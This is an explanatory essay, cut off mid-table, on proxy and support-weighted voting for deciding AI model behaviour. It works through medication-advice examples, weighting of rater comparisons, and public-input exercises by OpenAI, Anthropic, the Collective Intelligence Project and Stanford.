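# Proxy and support-weighted voting on how AI models should behave: what the designs guarantee and where they fail

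## The decision, the parties and the voting terms

In proxy voting, a person lets someone else cast their vote. Shareholders of large companies have long voted this way, and since the 1960s economists and computer scientists have proposed it for politics. Support-weighted voting is the version in which each representative casts one vote for every person who chose them. AI companies now have a reason to consider these methods, because they have begun to ask users and the public how their models should behave and must then decide whose answers count and for how much. Few people will study dozens of questions about a chatbot's conduct, but many could name an organisation they would trust to do it for them.

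The developer, the company that trains the model, poses the question and acts on the result. Users or a wider public hold the votes. A *proxy* (or representative) is a person, organisation or AI system that votes on behalf of others, and a *supporter* is someone who has assigned their vote to a proxy. The developer decides how far the result binds it. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, any employee may propose a change to the company's written rules for model behaviour, and a group from several departments approves the final text (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Public feedback is one input among several. A public vote at such a company is advisory unless the company promises beforehand to follow it.

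### What people vote on

The most visible thing to vote on is a clause in a written specification. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024, and it is meant more for human readers than for the model. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included a commitment that people "should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products. People could disagree about what this covers, for example whether the maximum daily dose of a painkiller is safety-critical information or medical advice that a pharmacist ought to give.

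Clauses also change, so people who vote on the wording of one may find it gone a year later. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) regroups the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also adjusted some defaults and retired much of its detailed style guidance in the same revision.

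A *default* is what the model does when nobody has told it otherwise. OpenAI separates defaults from hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build products on its models can override. The model may change some defaults, such as tone and style, based on hints in the conversation, but it should depart from others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only on an explicit instruction. A vote on a hard rule binds everybody, including the people who lost, while a vote on a default mostly binds those who never change their settings, since a losing minority can often get what it wanted by asking for it. A voter could reasonably support a cautious default and oppose the same caution as a hard rule, so the developer has to say which of the two is on the ballot.

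The smallest decision is a comparison between two answers. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. One answer explains the interaction and gives a dose, and the other says to ring a pharmacist. A rater picks the better answer, and the developer trains the model on many thousands of such choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No single choice sets a rule, but together they can change the model's behaviour as much as a written rule would, even though the raters may never have seen the general question their choices answered.

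### Four ways to use a vote

Each user has one vote. Under *direct voting*, the user reads the question and answers it. Under *proxy voting*, the user may name a proxy, who votes for both of them. A proxy's *voting weight* is the number of votes it casts. Under *support-weighted representation*, that weight equals the number of supporters, and the votes cannot be passed on to anyone else. For example, an association with 420 supporters casts 420 votes.

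In *liquid democracy*, each person votes directly or delegates, and a delegate may pass on all the votes they hold, which ordinary proxy voting forbids. If Ana delegates to Ben, and Ben wants to delegate to Carla, liquid democracy lets Carla vote with a weight of three. Under ordinary proxy voting, Ben has to vote himself, with a weight of two, for Ana's vote to count. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, distinguish the two systems by whether delegated votes can be passed on.

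Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos's survey of the mathematical work, *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, found that papers use different and even conflicting terms for closely related notions; some call the person at the end of a delegation chain a "guru". The survey includes a representative's own vote in their weight, which makes sense when representatives are voters. An organisation has no vote of its own, so its weight is its number of supporters. The survey also distinguishes weight from *voting power*, a voter's actual influence on the outcome, which need not be proportional to weight.

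### From Dodgson to Ford

The idea that a vote can be transferred after it is cast goes back at least to 1884 and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll. Britain was about to extend the franchise, and in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* Dodgson argued for large districts with several seats and a single vote for each elector. Under that system, popular candidates receive more votes than they need. The Proportional Representation Society proposed that electors rank the candidates so that surplus votes could move down the list. Dodgson thought ranking would puzzle many electors and showed by example that it could elect the wrong person. The remaining option was to let candidates transfer their votes themselves.

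Dodgson's own example has five seats and 60,001 votes. The quota for one seat is the first whole number above 60,001 divided by six, which is 10,001. Candidate C, a "red", has 15,000 votes and is elected. Two other reds, B and D, have 7,500 and 8,001, so neither reaches the quota. The three pool their votes (Dodgson's word is "club") for a total of 30,501. Three seats require 30,001, so all three reds are elected. Three "blue" candidates pool 23,000 votes and take the other two seats.

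Dodgson wrote that the vote becomes the candidate's "absolute property", and argued that an elector who cannot trust a candidate with it should not send that candidate to Parliament. The argument is weaker than it seems, because I may trust someone's judgment on bills and know nothing about the colleagues they would favour.

 

Eighty-three years later, the economist Gordon Tullock gave the choice back to the voter. In the last chapter of *Toward a Mathematics of Politics* (1967), he proposed a legislature in which every representative casts as many votes as they received. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, notes that representatives' pay and speaking time would rise with the votes they held, and that citizens could name themselves as their own representatives, follow the debates by broadcast and vote "by wire". This is nearly the modern form of support-weighted representation,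 but as Behrens (2017) points out in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, voters could not choose different representatives for different subjects or take their vote back immediately.

Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, added the missing power to recall a proxy. Citizens would vote through a home computer console or delegate their vote for as long as they liked, and could withdraw the delegation from one hour to the next. Miller expected most of them to vote directly on major issues and leave minor ones to a proxy. Miller also thought instant recall would free representatives to change their minds, since those who did could lose old supporters and gain new ones who shared the new view. The economist Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that this might make politics move too fast for people who think about it but are outside the political elite. According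 to Green-Armytage, Shubik proposed holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

The idea that delegates could pass votes on came last. In *Delegative Democracy*, Ford (2002) proposed replacing mass elections with a system in which each voter chooses where to transfer their vote, based on real relationships of trust. Behrens, who helped write the voting software LiquidFeedback, thinks Ford may have been the first to let delegates pass votes on. Green-Armytage reads the proposal more narrowly, as a way for delegates who do not take part in a committee to lend their votes to someone on it, and dates general re-delegation to work from 2005 and 2008. In *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, Ford (2018) traces the term "liquid democracy" to a user called "sayke" on a defunct wiki and adds that it has no standard definition. According to Grossi and colleagues, its present meaning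 took hold around 2009.

### Questions of fact and questions of preference

People delegate for two reasons that are easy to confuse. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact, a voter may delegate to someone they think is more likely to know it, and a good proxy adds knowledge to the vote. When a question is a matter of preference, such as how much risk an adult may choose to run, a proxy can only represent the supporter well or badly. Grossi and colleagues sort the mathematical models by this distinction, calling the first kind epistemic and the second preferential. The distinction matters when applying a theorem to an AI model's behaviour, because a proof that delegation finds the truth more often doesn't apply to questions of preference.

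Most questions about model behaviour involve both facts and value judgments. OpenAI contrasts them with mathematics, where success has an objective test and intelligence can often replace detailed rules, whereas what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and on value judgments that people do not share. But anyone deciding how freely an assistant should discuss medicines would also want to know how often it gets a dose wrong, and how many people who are told to see a clinician actually do. Evidence can answer those questions, but it can't determine how many bad outcomes are acceptable in exchange for giving everyone else a quick answer.

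Green-Armytage offers a simple model that keeps the two parts separate. A voter has a true position on a numerical scale, *p*, which reflects their values and interests. Because they know the subject imperfectly, they vote for *p* + *e*, where *e* is an error. The cost to the voter is the squared distance between the vote and the true position. A voter who votes directly therefore expects to lose the average of *e*². Now let a proxy have the true position *q* and make an error *f*. If the proxy's errors average out to zero, a supporter expects to lose

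(*q* − *p*)² + the average of *f*².

The first term measures the gap in values and the second measures the proxy's ignorance. Delegating helps when their sum is smaller than the average of *e*².

Suppose a user's values put them at 6 on a ten-point scale, and their poor grasp of pharmacology gives an average squared error of 9. A proxy with values at 5 and an average squared error of 1 lowers the expected loss from 9 to 1 + 1 = 2. A second proxy knows everything about medicines but has values at 2. The loss is then 16, so the user would do better to vote alone, because the proxy's expertise does not make up for the large gap in values. In practice the user cannot see *q* either, and Green-Armytage adds a further error for misjudging what a representative stands for.

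The same model gives some meaning to a "better" result even where preferences differ. Green-Armytage measures how far the actual result is from the median vote that would emerge if every voter were fully informed. This measure takes everyone's values as given, and a developer cannot use it to judge whether those values are good or whether the right people had a vote.

### A running example: medication advice

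A fictional developer must choose how readily its assistant gives specific medication advice. The scale runs from 0, where the assistant always refers the user to a clinician, to 10, where it always answers. The developer asks 1,000 users, and each backs one of three organisations. A patients' association has 420 supporters and votes for 8. A nurses' body has 230 and votes for 5. A safety group has 350 and votes for 2.

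The developer still needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many votes into one result. One candidate is the *weighted median*. To find it, the developer sorts the votes from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and takes the position where the sum passes half the total weight.

| Position | Proxy | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safety group | 350 | 350 |
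| 5 | Nurses' body | 230 | 580 |
| 8 | Patients' association | 420 | 1,000 |

Half of 1,000 is 500. The count stands at 350 after the safety group and passes 500 with the nurses' body, so the weighted median is 5. The *weighted mean* multiplies each position by its votes, adds up the products and divides by the total:

(420 × 8 + 230 × 5 + 350 × 2) / 1,000 = (3,360 + 1,150 + 700) / 1,000 = 5.21.

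A third rule, under which the position with the most votes wins, would give 8, although 580 of the 1,000 votes are for something lower. The median, 5, avoids that. If each proxy prefers whichever option is nearer its own position, 5 beats 8 by 580 votes to 420 and beats 2 by 650 to 350. The nurses' body has the fewest supporters of the three but gets exactly the result it asked for, so a party's influence on the result can be only loosely related to its voting weight.

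The median and the mean happen to be close with these numbers. If 81 users moved from the safety group to the patients' association, the association would hold 501 votes and the median would rise from 5 to 8, while the mean would rise only to about 5.70.

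## How AI developers collect public and user preferences today

AI companies seldom count each person once, as the medication vote did with its 1,000 users. Much of their evidence about preferences comes from people comparing answers, and those who make more comparisons have more weight. Companies and research groups have also run surveys and forums with between a few hundred and several thousand participants, and they combine the responses in different ways.

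### Paid raters and user ratings

In RLHF, raters choose between answers. The developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a rater would pick, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer chooses the raters and the prompts and writes the instructions. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited Americans through the platform Surge AI and paid them at least $15.50 an hour to compare chatbots. They used the comparisons to test the finished models, not to train them.

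The usual training method sums the reward model's errors over all comparisons, counting each comparison equally. A rater who supplies *n* of the *N* comparisons therefore has *n*/*N* of the weight, so someone with 500 comparisons has ten times the weight of someone with 50. Suppose 110 raters compare a direct answer about ibuprofen with a cautious one. Ten of them work full time and always prefer the direct answer. The other hundred work a few hours each and choose it 30% of the time.

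| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Choices for the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 full-time | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 part-time | 50 | 5,000 | 1,500 |

The direct answer wins 6,500 of 10,000 comparisons, or 65%, so the reward model learns to score it higher, although 100 of the 110 raters usually chose the cautious one. The developer could reverse this by giving each rater, instead of each comparison, the same weight. The direct answer's share would then be (10 × 100% + 100 × 30%) / 110, or about 36%. The choice of weighting makes no difference on questions where all the raters agree, but it matters on contested questions, which are the ones a developer would most want to put to a vote.

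Ratings from ordinary users have the same problem, and they also lack quotas. If a developer trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its app, a user who clicks 200 times a year has 200 times the weight of a user who clicks once, and a user who never clicks has none. Nobody chose these weights, and users do not know what they are.

A developer can't correct for the makeup of its rater pool unless it has recorded who the raters are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the PRISM dataset, which links the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their demographic details and stated preferences, so that researchers can see whose judgments a pooled result reflects.

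### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI has also asked the public more directly. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI chose because people could reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

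OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers to see which ones the Spec favoured. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and a different model might read it differently. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the text, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. The average could also be 80% even if a minority disagreed with the Spec nearly every time. OpenAI left disagreements among participants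 for later research.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into wording. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants.

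OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, gives the old and new wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allowed political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerned, and kept the ban on exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups. OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to individuals, because of the risk of mass targeting. It deferred another, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three outcomes.

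Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults, which he presented as a matter of treating adult users as adults (Nolan, 2025). The survey may not have influenced this decision, since OwnYourAI notes that the participants' view matched what OpenAI already intended. The participants and OpenAI also differed little on the political clarification. Of these three proposals, they clearly disagreed only on tailored political content, and OpenAI kept its policy.

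OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing. Participants judged one answer at a time, and they can't tell from a single persuasive message what happens when a model writes ten million of them. But this is also an argument for giving voters more information before they vote. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Participants therefore have the least influence over the hard rules, which they can't override by changing a setting.

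The survey may have given some participants more weight than others. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, so someone who reviewed 20 prompts supplied 120 comparisons and someone who reviewed 5 supplied 30. If OpenAI simply pooled the rankings, the first participant had four times the weight of the second.

A follow-up used an explicit formula. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, took the criteria that participants had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and used them to score new answers. Each criterion that an answer satisfies adds

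average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

to the score, which the researchers then divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but with steeply diminishing returns. If sixteen people rate a criterion at 5 on average, it adds 5 × 2 = 10. Participants could also write criteria of their own, which nobody else rated. If the author of one of these gives it a 10, it adds 10 × 1 = 10, so one enthusiast can match sixteen moderate supporters. One extra point from the lone author raises the total by 1, while one extra point from any of the sixteen raises it by an eighth.

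Hitzig and colleagues use the score to compare models and say that better methods may exist. In a test with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The score ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's averaged ranking, so it reflected the crowd's views better than any particular member's. The researchers also made a shorter version that keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. They warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

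### Group-aware consensus in Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Counting comparisons gives the most influence to whoever makes the most of them, while the largest group has the advantage if each person counts equally. An older experiment tried to limit the largest group's advantage. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

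Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The organisers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, the organisers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

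Polis groups participants by their voting patterns. It places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters; here it found two. The *group-aware consensus* score of a statement is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for every other group:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

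Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Y | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |

The two statements get similar totals in an ordinary count, but Y scores far higher because most of group B rejects X. The score also gives individual votes different weight. A member of B who switches to "agree" raises that group's agreement rate by 1/200, while a member of A raises theirs by 1/800, so on statement Y one person in B moves the score about four times as far as one person in A. This protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to detect them as a group, rather than spreading them across both clusters.

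Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Then they merged similar statements, so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had typed it. They also reworded each statement as an instruction, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model uses such instructions to compare answers, whereas in ordinary RLHF human raters compare them. The researchers did not weight the principles by their scores, so one that barely passed counted as much as one that nearly everybody supported.

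Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully a model followed its constitution. On questions from opinion polls, the publicly guided model's answers matched those of every American political group slightly less well than the other model's, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, and the model more often declined to give an opinion.

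### Global Dialogues and the Stanford forum

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs a larger exercise, Global Dialogues. In 2025 it held six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*. The project recruits people from different demographic groups, uses AI to translate and guide the discussion, and asks participants for their judgments after seeing the trade-offs and other people's views. It combines answers partly by *bridging*, which favours positions that people from opposing groups accept. The group-aware score in Polis is one form of bridging.

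How much each participant counts depends on which result is used. Under a bridging score, a member of a small group can count for more, as in the Polis example. A simple percentage counts each respondent once, unless the organisers adjust the sample. By that measure, 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Many people seem more willing to credit AI with good judgment than to give it authority, so a developer who asked only one of these questions could misread their views.

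The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The organisation also turns public views into tests of models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with more than 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias. Such a test can influence a developer that cares about its score, even without a vote on the developer's rules.

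A forum at Stanford University put more effort into informing its participants. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, names Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. The lab used *Deliberative Polling*, in which a representative sample receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts before giving its opinions. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefings for accuracy and balance.

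Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before completing it. The single-number scale in the medication example could not record a conditional answer like this. For example, someone who chose 3 might accept 7 if the assistant first asked what other medicines the user takes.

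Each participant in such a forum counts once, but sampling from two countries can also weight their residents unequally. India has about four times the population of the United States, so if the organisers took equal samples and reported one combined figure, each US resident would have about four times the influence of each Indian resident. Reporting the countries separately avoids this, but a company with one global default must still combine the results somehow.

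### Who has the final say

The organisers of these exercises do not describe any promise by a developer to adopt the results. The Democracy Levels framework, proposed by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues in 2024, ranks such arrangements by how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred from its leadership to a democratic process. At the bottom, the leadership decides alone. At higher levels, a public process informs the leadership's decisions, and at still higher levels it makes decisions that bind the leadership. The collective alignment survey and the Stanford forum belong near the bottom because they only inform decisions. Better briefings or a larger sample would improve the advice, but the developer would still be free to reject it.

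OpenAI's latest revision of the Model Spec, in October 2026, kept the same division of authority. By the company's own description, reported by Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, though the company could still be choosing which feedback to follow.

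The company also decides what counts as a matter of principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and objects that OpenAI removed or reduced guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious" while saying it was retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz considers love of humanity much more than a style. Regardless of who is right, if the public voted only on what the company calls principles, it could not vote on that cut.

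Anthropic likewise writes its own constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The explanations make the 2023 method harder to repeat. People can vote "agree" or "disagree" on a one-line principle, but a single vote on a long argument can't show whether they accept its conclusion but reject some of its reasons.

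Many voters want more than an advisory role. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered American voters in which supporters of both main parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, so its wording deserves some caution. The poll also leaves open which decisions the public should make. A company could start modestly by promising to adopt any change to a model's default behaviour that wins a set majority, within legal and safety limits published before the vote.

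### What delegation would add

None of the organisers describes a way for people to appoint someone to answer for them, so those who do not take part have no say. The Collective Intelligence Project tests "digital twins", AI models that try to reproduce the views of demographic groups, but a group's members do not appoint the model that imitates them.

Delegation would represent people more continuously than one-off surveys do. OpenAI surveyed people about answers related to the February 2025 edition of the Spec, and by October 2026 it had reorganised the whole document. When Hitzig and colleagues invited the original participants, about 1,000 people, to a follow-up, 685 took part. A proxy with a standing mandate could read each new draft and object if the wording did not match what their supporters had asked for. The Collective Intelligence Project plans to consult the same panel members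 repeatedly, which would also improve continuity, but each member would have to keep answering.

A participant who completed 20 prompts in OpenAI's survey read 80 answers and rated six criteria for each prompt, or 120 in all. Few of ChatGPT's users would do this without payment. In the medication example, the patients' association could do the reading once for its 420 supporters, who would only have to decide whether they trusted it. Supporters who choose a proxy carelessly save the same effort but get a worse representative. Unlike delegation, a random sample can include people who would never have volunteered or chosen a proxy.

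Proxies could also bargain. OpenAI admits that its participants judged behaviours in isolation, for example considering erotica without considering children's safety. A respondent can rank the four answers on the screen and suggest criteria, but can't offer a concession on one rule in return for a concession on another. Suppose the patients' association, at 8, mainly wants quick answers about common painkillers, and the safety group, at 2, mainly fears dangerous combinations of drugs. A count of their positions would produce a 5, which neither wants. They could instead agree that the assistant will give standard doses of common medicines after asking what else the user takes, and will refer everyone else to a pharmacist. Together they represent 770 of the 1,000 users.

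## Giving representatives the weight of their supporters

Before users can choose a proxy, the developer must decide who may stand. *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, classifies systems of representation by who may stand and by whether representatives may pass the votes they hold to someone else. Support-weighted representation can work with any rule about who may stand.

### Who may stand

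The most open rule lets any user stand as a proxy. Supporters can then probably find someone who thinks much as they do, but if sixty people stand, few voters will read all their statements about medication advice, and sixty proxies would struggle to negotiate with one another. Pivato and Soh Voutsa (2019), in *Weighted Representative Democracy*, let voters choose any legislator but limit the number of seats. Each voter picks a candidate, the least popular candidates drop out until there are only as many left as there are seats, and voters whose candidate is out pick again from those who remain. Everyone ends up with a representative they picked, though for some it is a second choice.

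A fixed list is easier to run, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. In the medication vote, the safety group stood at 2 on the scale, the nurses' body at 5 and the patients' association at 8. Suppose the median user, who has as many users below them as above, would choose 4.6. If the developer leaves the nurses' body off the list, its supporters move to the nearer of the other two organisations. Everyone below 5, which is more than half of the users, now backs the safety group. The result falls from 5 to 2, even though no user has changed their mind and the developer has counted every supporter correctly.

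The developer could instead admit any organisation that meets published conditions, such as disclosing its funding and attracting 20 supporters out of 1,000. Organisations have staff who can read drafts, and supporters can check their records. But they mostly exist where people had a reason to organise. Patients with a chronic illness have an association, while people who take an occasional painkiller usually don't. Admitting individuals who attract the same number of supporters would help fill these gaps.

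### The proxy nearest the median user

Once the list of proxies is settled, support-weighting gives a strong guarantee for any question with a single scale. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) proved that if every voter backs the nearest proxy, the weighted median is always the position of the proxy closest to the median voter.

To prove this, let *m* be the median user's position and *P* the proxy nearest to it. A user at *m* or above is at least as close to *P* as to any lower proxy, so that user backs *P* or a higher proxy. At least half of all users are at *m* or above, so *P* and the proxies above it hold at least half of the votes. By the same reasoning, *P* and the proxies below it also hold at least half. A count from the bottom of the scale must therefore reach half of the votes at *P*. In the medication vote, proxies at 5 or above hold 650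 votes and proxies at 5 or below hold 580.

The proof holds however opinion is spread along the scale and however many organisations stand at each end. Suppose the safety group splits into three bodies, at 1, 2 and 3. If every organisation had one vote, the result would be 3, the median of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. With support-weighting it stays at 5, because the nurses' body, at 5, is still the closest to the median user, who is at 4.6. Founding more organisations doesn't change the result unless one of them is closer to the median user than the nurses' body is.

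The guarantee's usefulness depends on which proxies are listed, since even the closest one may be far away. The guarantee also requires users to choose by position, but people often choose a name they know. The patients' association would need only 81 extra supporters, perhaps won by advertising, to move the result to 8. The calculation leaves out users who name no proxy, so the median in the theorem covers only the people who delegated. The proof also assumes that each proxy's stated position is sincere, an assumption questioned in a later section on strategic behaviour.

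Cohensius and colleagues also considered proxies who abstain when their vote would make no difference. With support-weighting, every proxy but the winner could leave, their supporters would move to whoever remained, and the result would be the same. Without weights, voters in the model keep dropping out until only one is left. That is the voter with the lowest position, because the model settles ties downwards. For a developer, this means a few organisations could lose interest halfway through without spoiling the result, provided their supporters can choose again.

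### Averages and long ballots

With the weighted mean, support-weighting can make a result worse. Cohensius and colleagues give an example that translates easily to the medication scale. Users are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so their true mean is 5. Two proxies stand at 2.5 and one at 10. Their unweighted mean is (2.5 + 2.5 + 10) / 3 = 5, which happens to be exactly right. If users back the nearest proxy, everyone below 6.25 chooses a proxy at 2.5 and everyone above it chooses the one at 10. The weighted mean is then

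0.625 × 2.5 + 0.375 × 10 = 5.31.

Such cases are unusual. When opinion is evenly spread and the proxies are a random sample of voters, weighting reduces the average error of the mean, and simulations with other distributions gave the same result. But when opinion is evenly spread, the weighted mean depends only on the two most extreme proxies. With organisations at 2 and 8, a third can stand anywhere between them and the mean will still be 5, because the supporters it takes from the first raise the mean by as much as those it takes from the second lower it. A moderate organisation therefore has no influence on the mean, though it could decide the result under the median.

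Long ballots of yes-or-no questions concentrate power in one proxy. In the model that Cohensius and colleagues use, each voter has a fixed probability of disagreeing with the majority on any question. If the ballot is long enough, nearly all voters who usually agree with the majority pick the proxy who disagrees with it least, because that proxy also matches them on the most questions. That proxy then holds more than half of the votes and decides every question. The researchers call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", though on questions of preference the "best expert" is the proxy with the most conventional views.

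Whether it is bad for one proxy to dominate depends on the number of proxies. Suppose voters' rates of disagreement with the majority are spread evenly between 0 and 66%. Five randomly chosen voters deciding by simple majority would go against the wider majority on about 20% of questions. If the other voters back them as proxies, the figure falls to 11%, the average disagreement rate of the most conventional of the five, who dominates the vote. With 51 randomly chosen voters, a simple majority does better, going against the wider majority on fewer than 1% of questions, compared with about 1.3% for the dominant proxy.

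Weighting did better on real preferences than in the model. Cohensius and colleagues used approval ballots from the 2002 French presidential election, rankings of sushi and students' rankings of university courses, and treated each candidate or pair of options as a yes-or-no question. Proxies who agreed with the majority more often attracted more supporters, but none became a dictator. Weighting improved the results in every dataset, except when samples from the French data were very small.

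### How well the proxies must cover opinion

A developer drawing up a list of proxies usually has to check whether it leaves anyone out before knowing who will vote. *Representative Proxy Voting* (Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2020) provides a test that uses only the options on the ballot. A set of proxies is *θ-representative* if, for a voter anywhere on the line, the voter's favourite option is no further than θ from the option that their nearest proxy votes for. θ is a fraction of the distance between the two extreme options.

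If users can vote for any whole number from 0 to 10, organisations at 2, 5 and 8 pass the test with θ = 0.2, which is two points on this scale. Users at 0 and 10 are served worst, because their closest proxies vote for 2 and 8.

The same three organisations fail badly if the ballot offers only three draft clauses, at 0, 5 and 10. A user at 3 prefers the clause at 5, but the nearest organisation is the safety group at 2, which votes for the clause at 0. Users switch from the lowest clause to the middle one at 2.5, but they switch from the safety group to the nurses' body at 3.5, so everyone between those points has a proxy who votes for the wrong clause. Anshelevich and colleagues prove more generally that wherever two neighbouring options are more than θ apart, voters have to change proxy at exactly the point where they change option. Spacing the proxies evenly therefore doesn't guarantee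 good coverage. On this ballot, proxies at 0, 5 and 10 would always vote for the clause their supporters prefer.

If each proxy must stand at one of the options, eight are always enough to keep every voter within two points on a ten-point scale, and some ballots need all eight. Tightening the limit to one point raises the number that is always enough to 18. If proxies may stand anywhere, seven are enough for the two-point limit, though some ballots need at least five. A set of proxies that passes the test also keeps the result within θ of what a direct vote would give, under any rule that picks whichever option beats every other head to head, as the median does on a line.

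A developer could draft the ballot, check the list of proxies against it and invite someone to fill any gap. Anshelevich and colleagues suggest that a proxy could be a policy position instead of an existing body. A developer might write down such a position and let people support it. Their results apply only when each person's views can be placed on a single line, which isn't possible for someone who wants frank answers about painkillers but great caution about antidepressants.

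### Agreement with a referendum

Pivato and Soh Voutsa drop the line altogether. They show that in a very large electorate, a weighted majority of representatives will almost certainly decide a yes-or-no question as a referendum would. Their abstract describes a representative's weight as determined by the number of voters represented, which sounds like a plain count of supporters. The formula is more demanding. As Soh Voutsa (2020), in *Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy*, restates it, the weight is

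number of supporters × (2 × average agreement − 1),

where average agreement is the probability that a supporter agrees with the representative on a future question. If 70 of a proxy's 100 supporters agree and 30 do not, the proxy's side is ahead by 40 among them, and 100 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 40. The weight is thus an estimate of the margin that the proxy's supporters would produce if they voted themselves.

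Suppose the medication ballot also asks whether the assistant may state the maximum dose of a prescription drug. The patients' association and the nurses' body vote yes, the safety group votes no, and supporters agree with their proxies at the usual rates.

| Proxy | Vote | Supporters | Agreement | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
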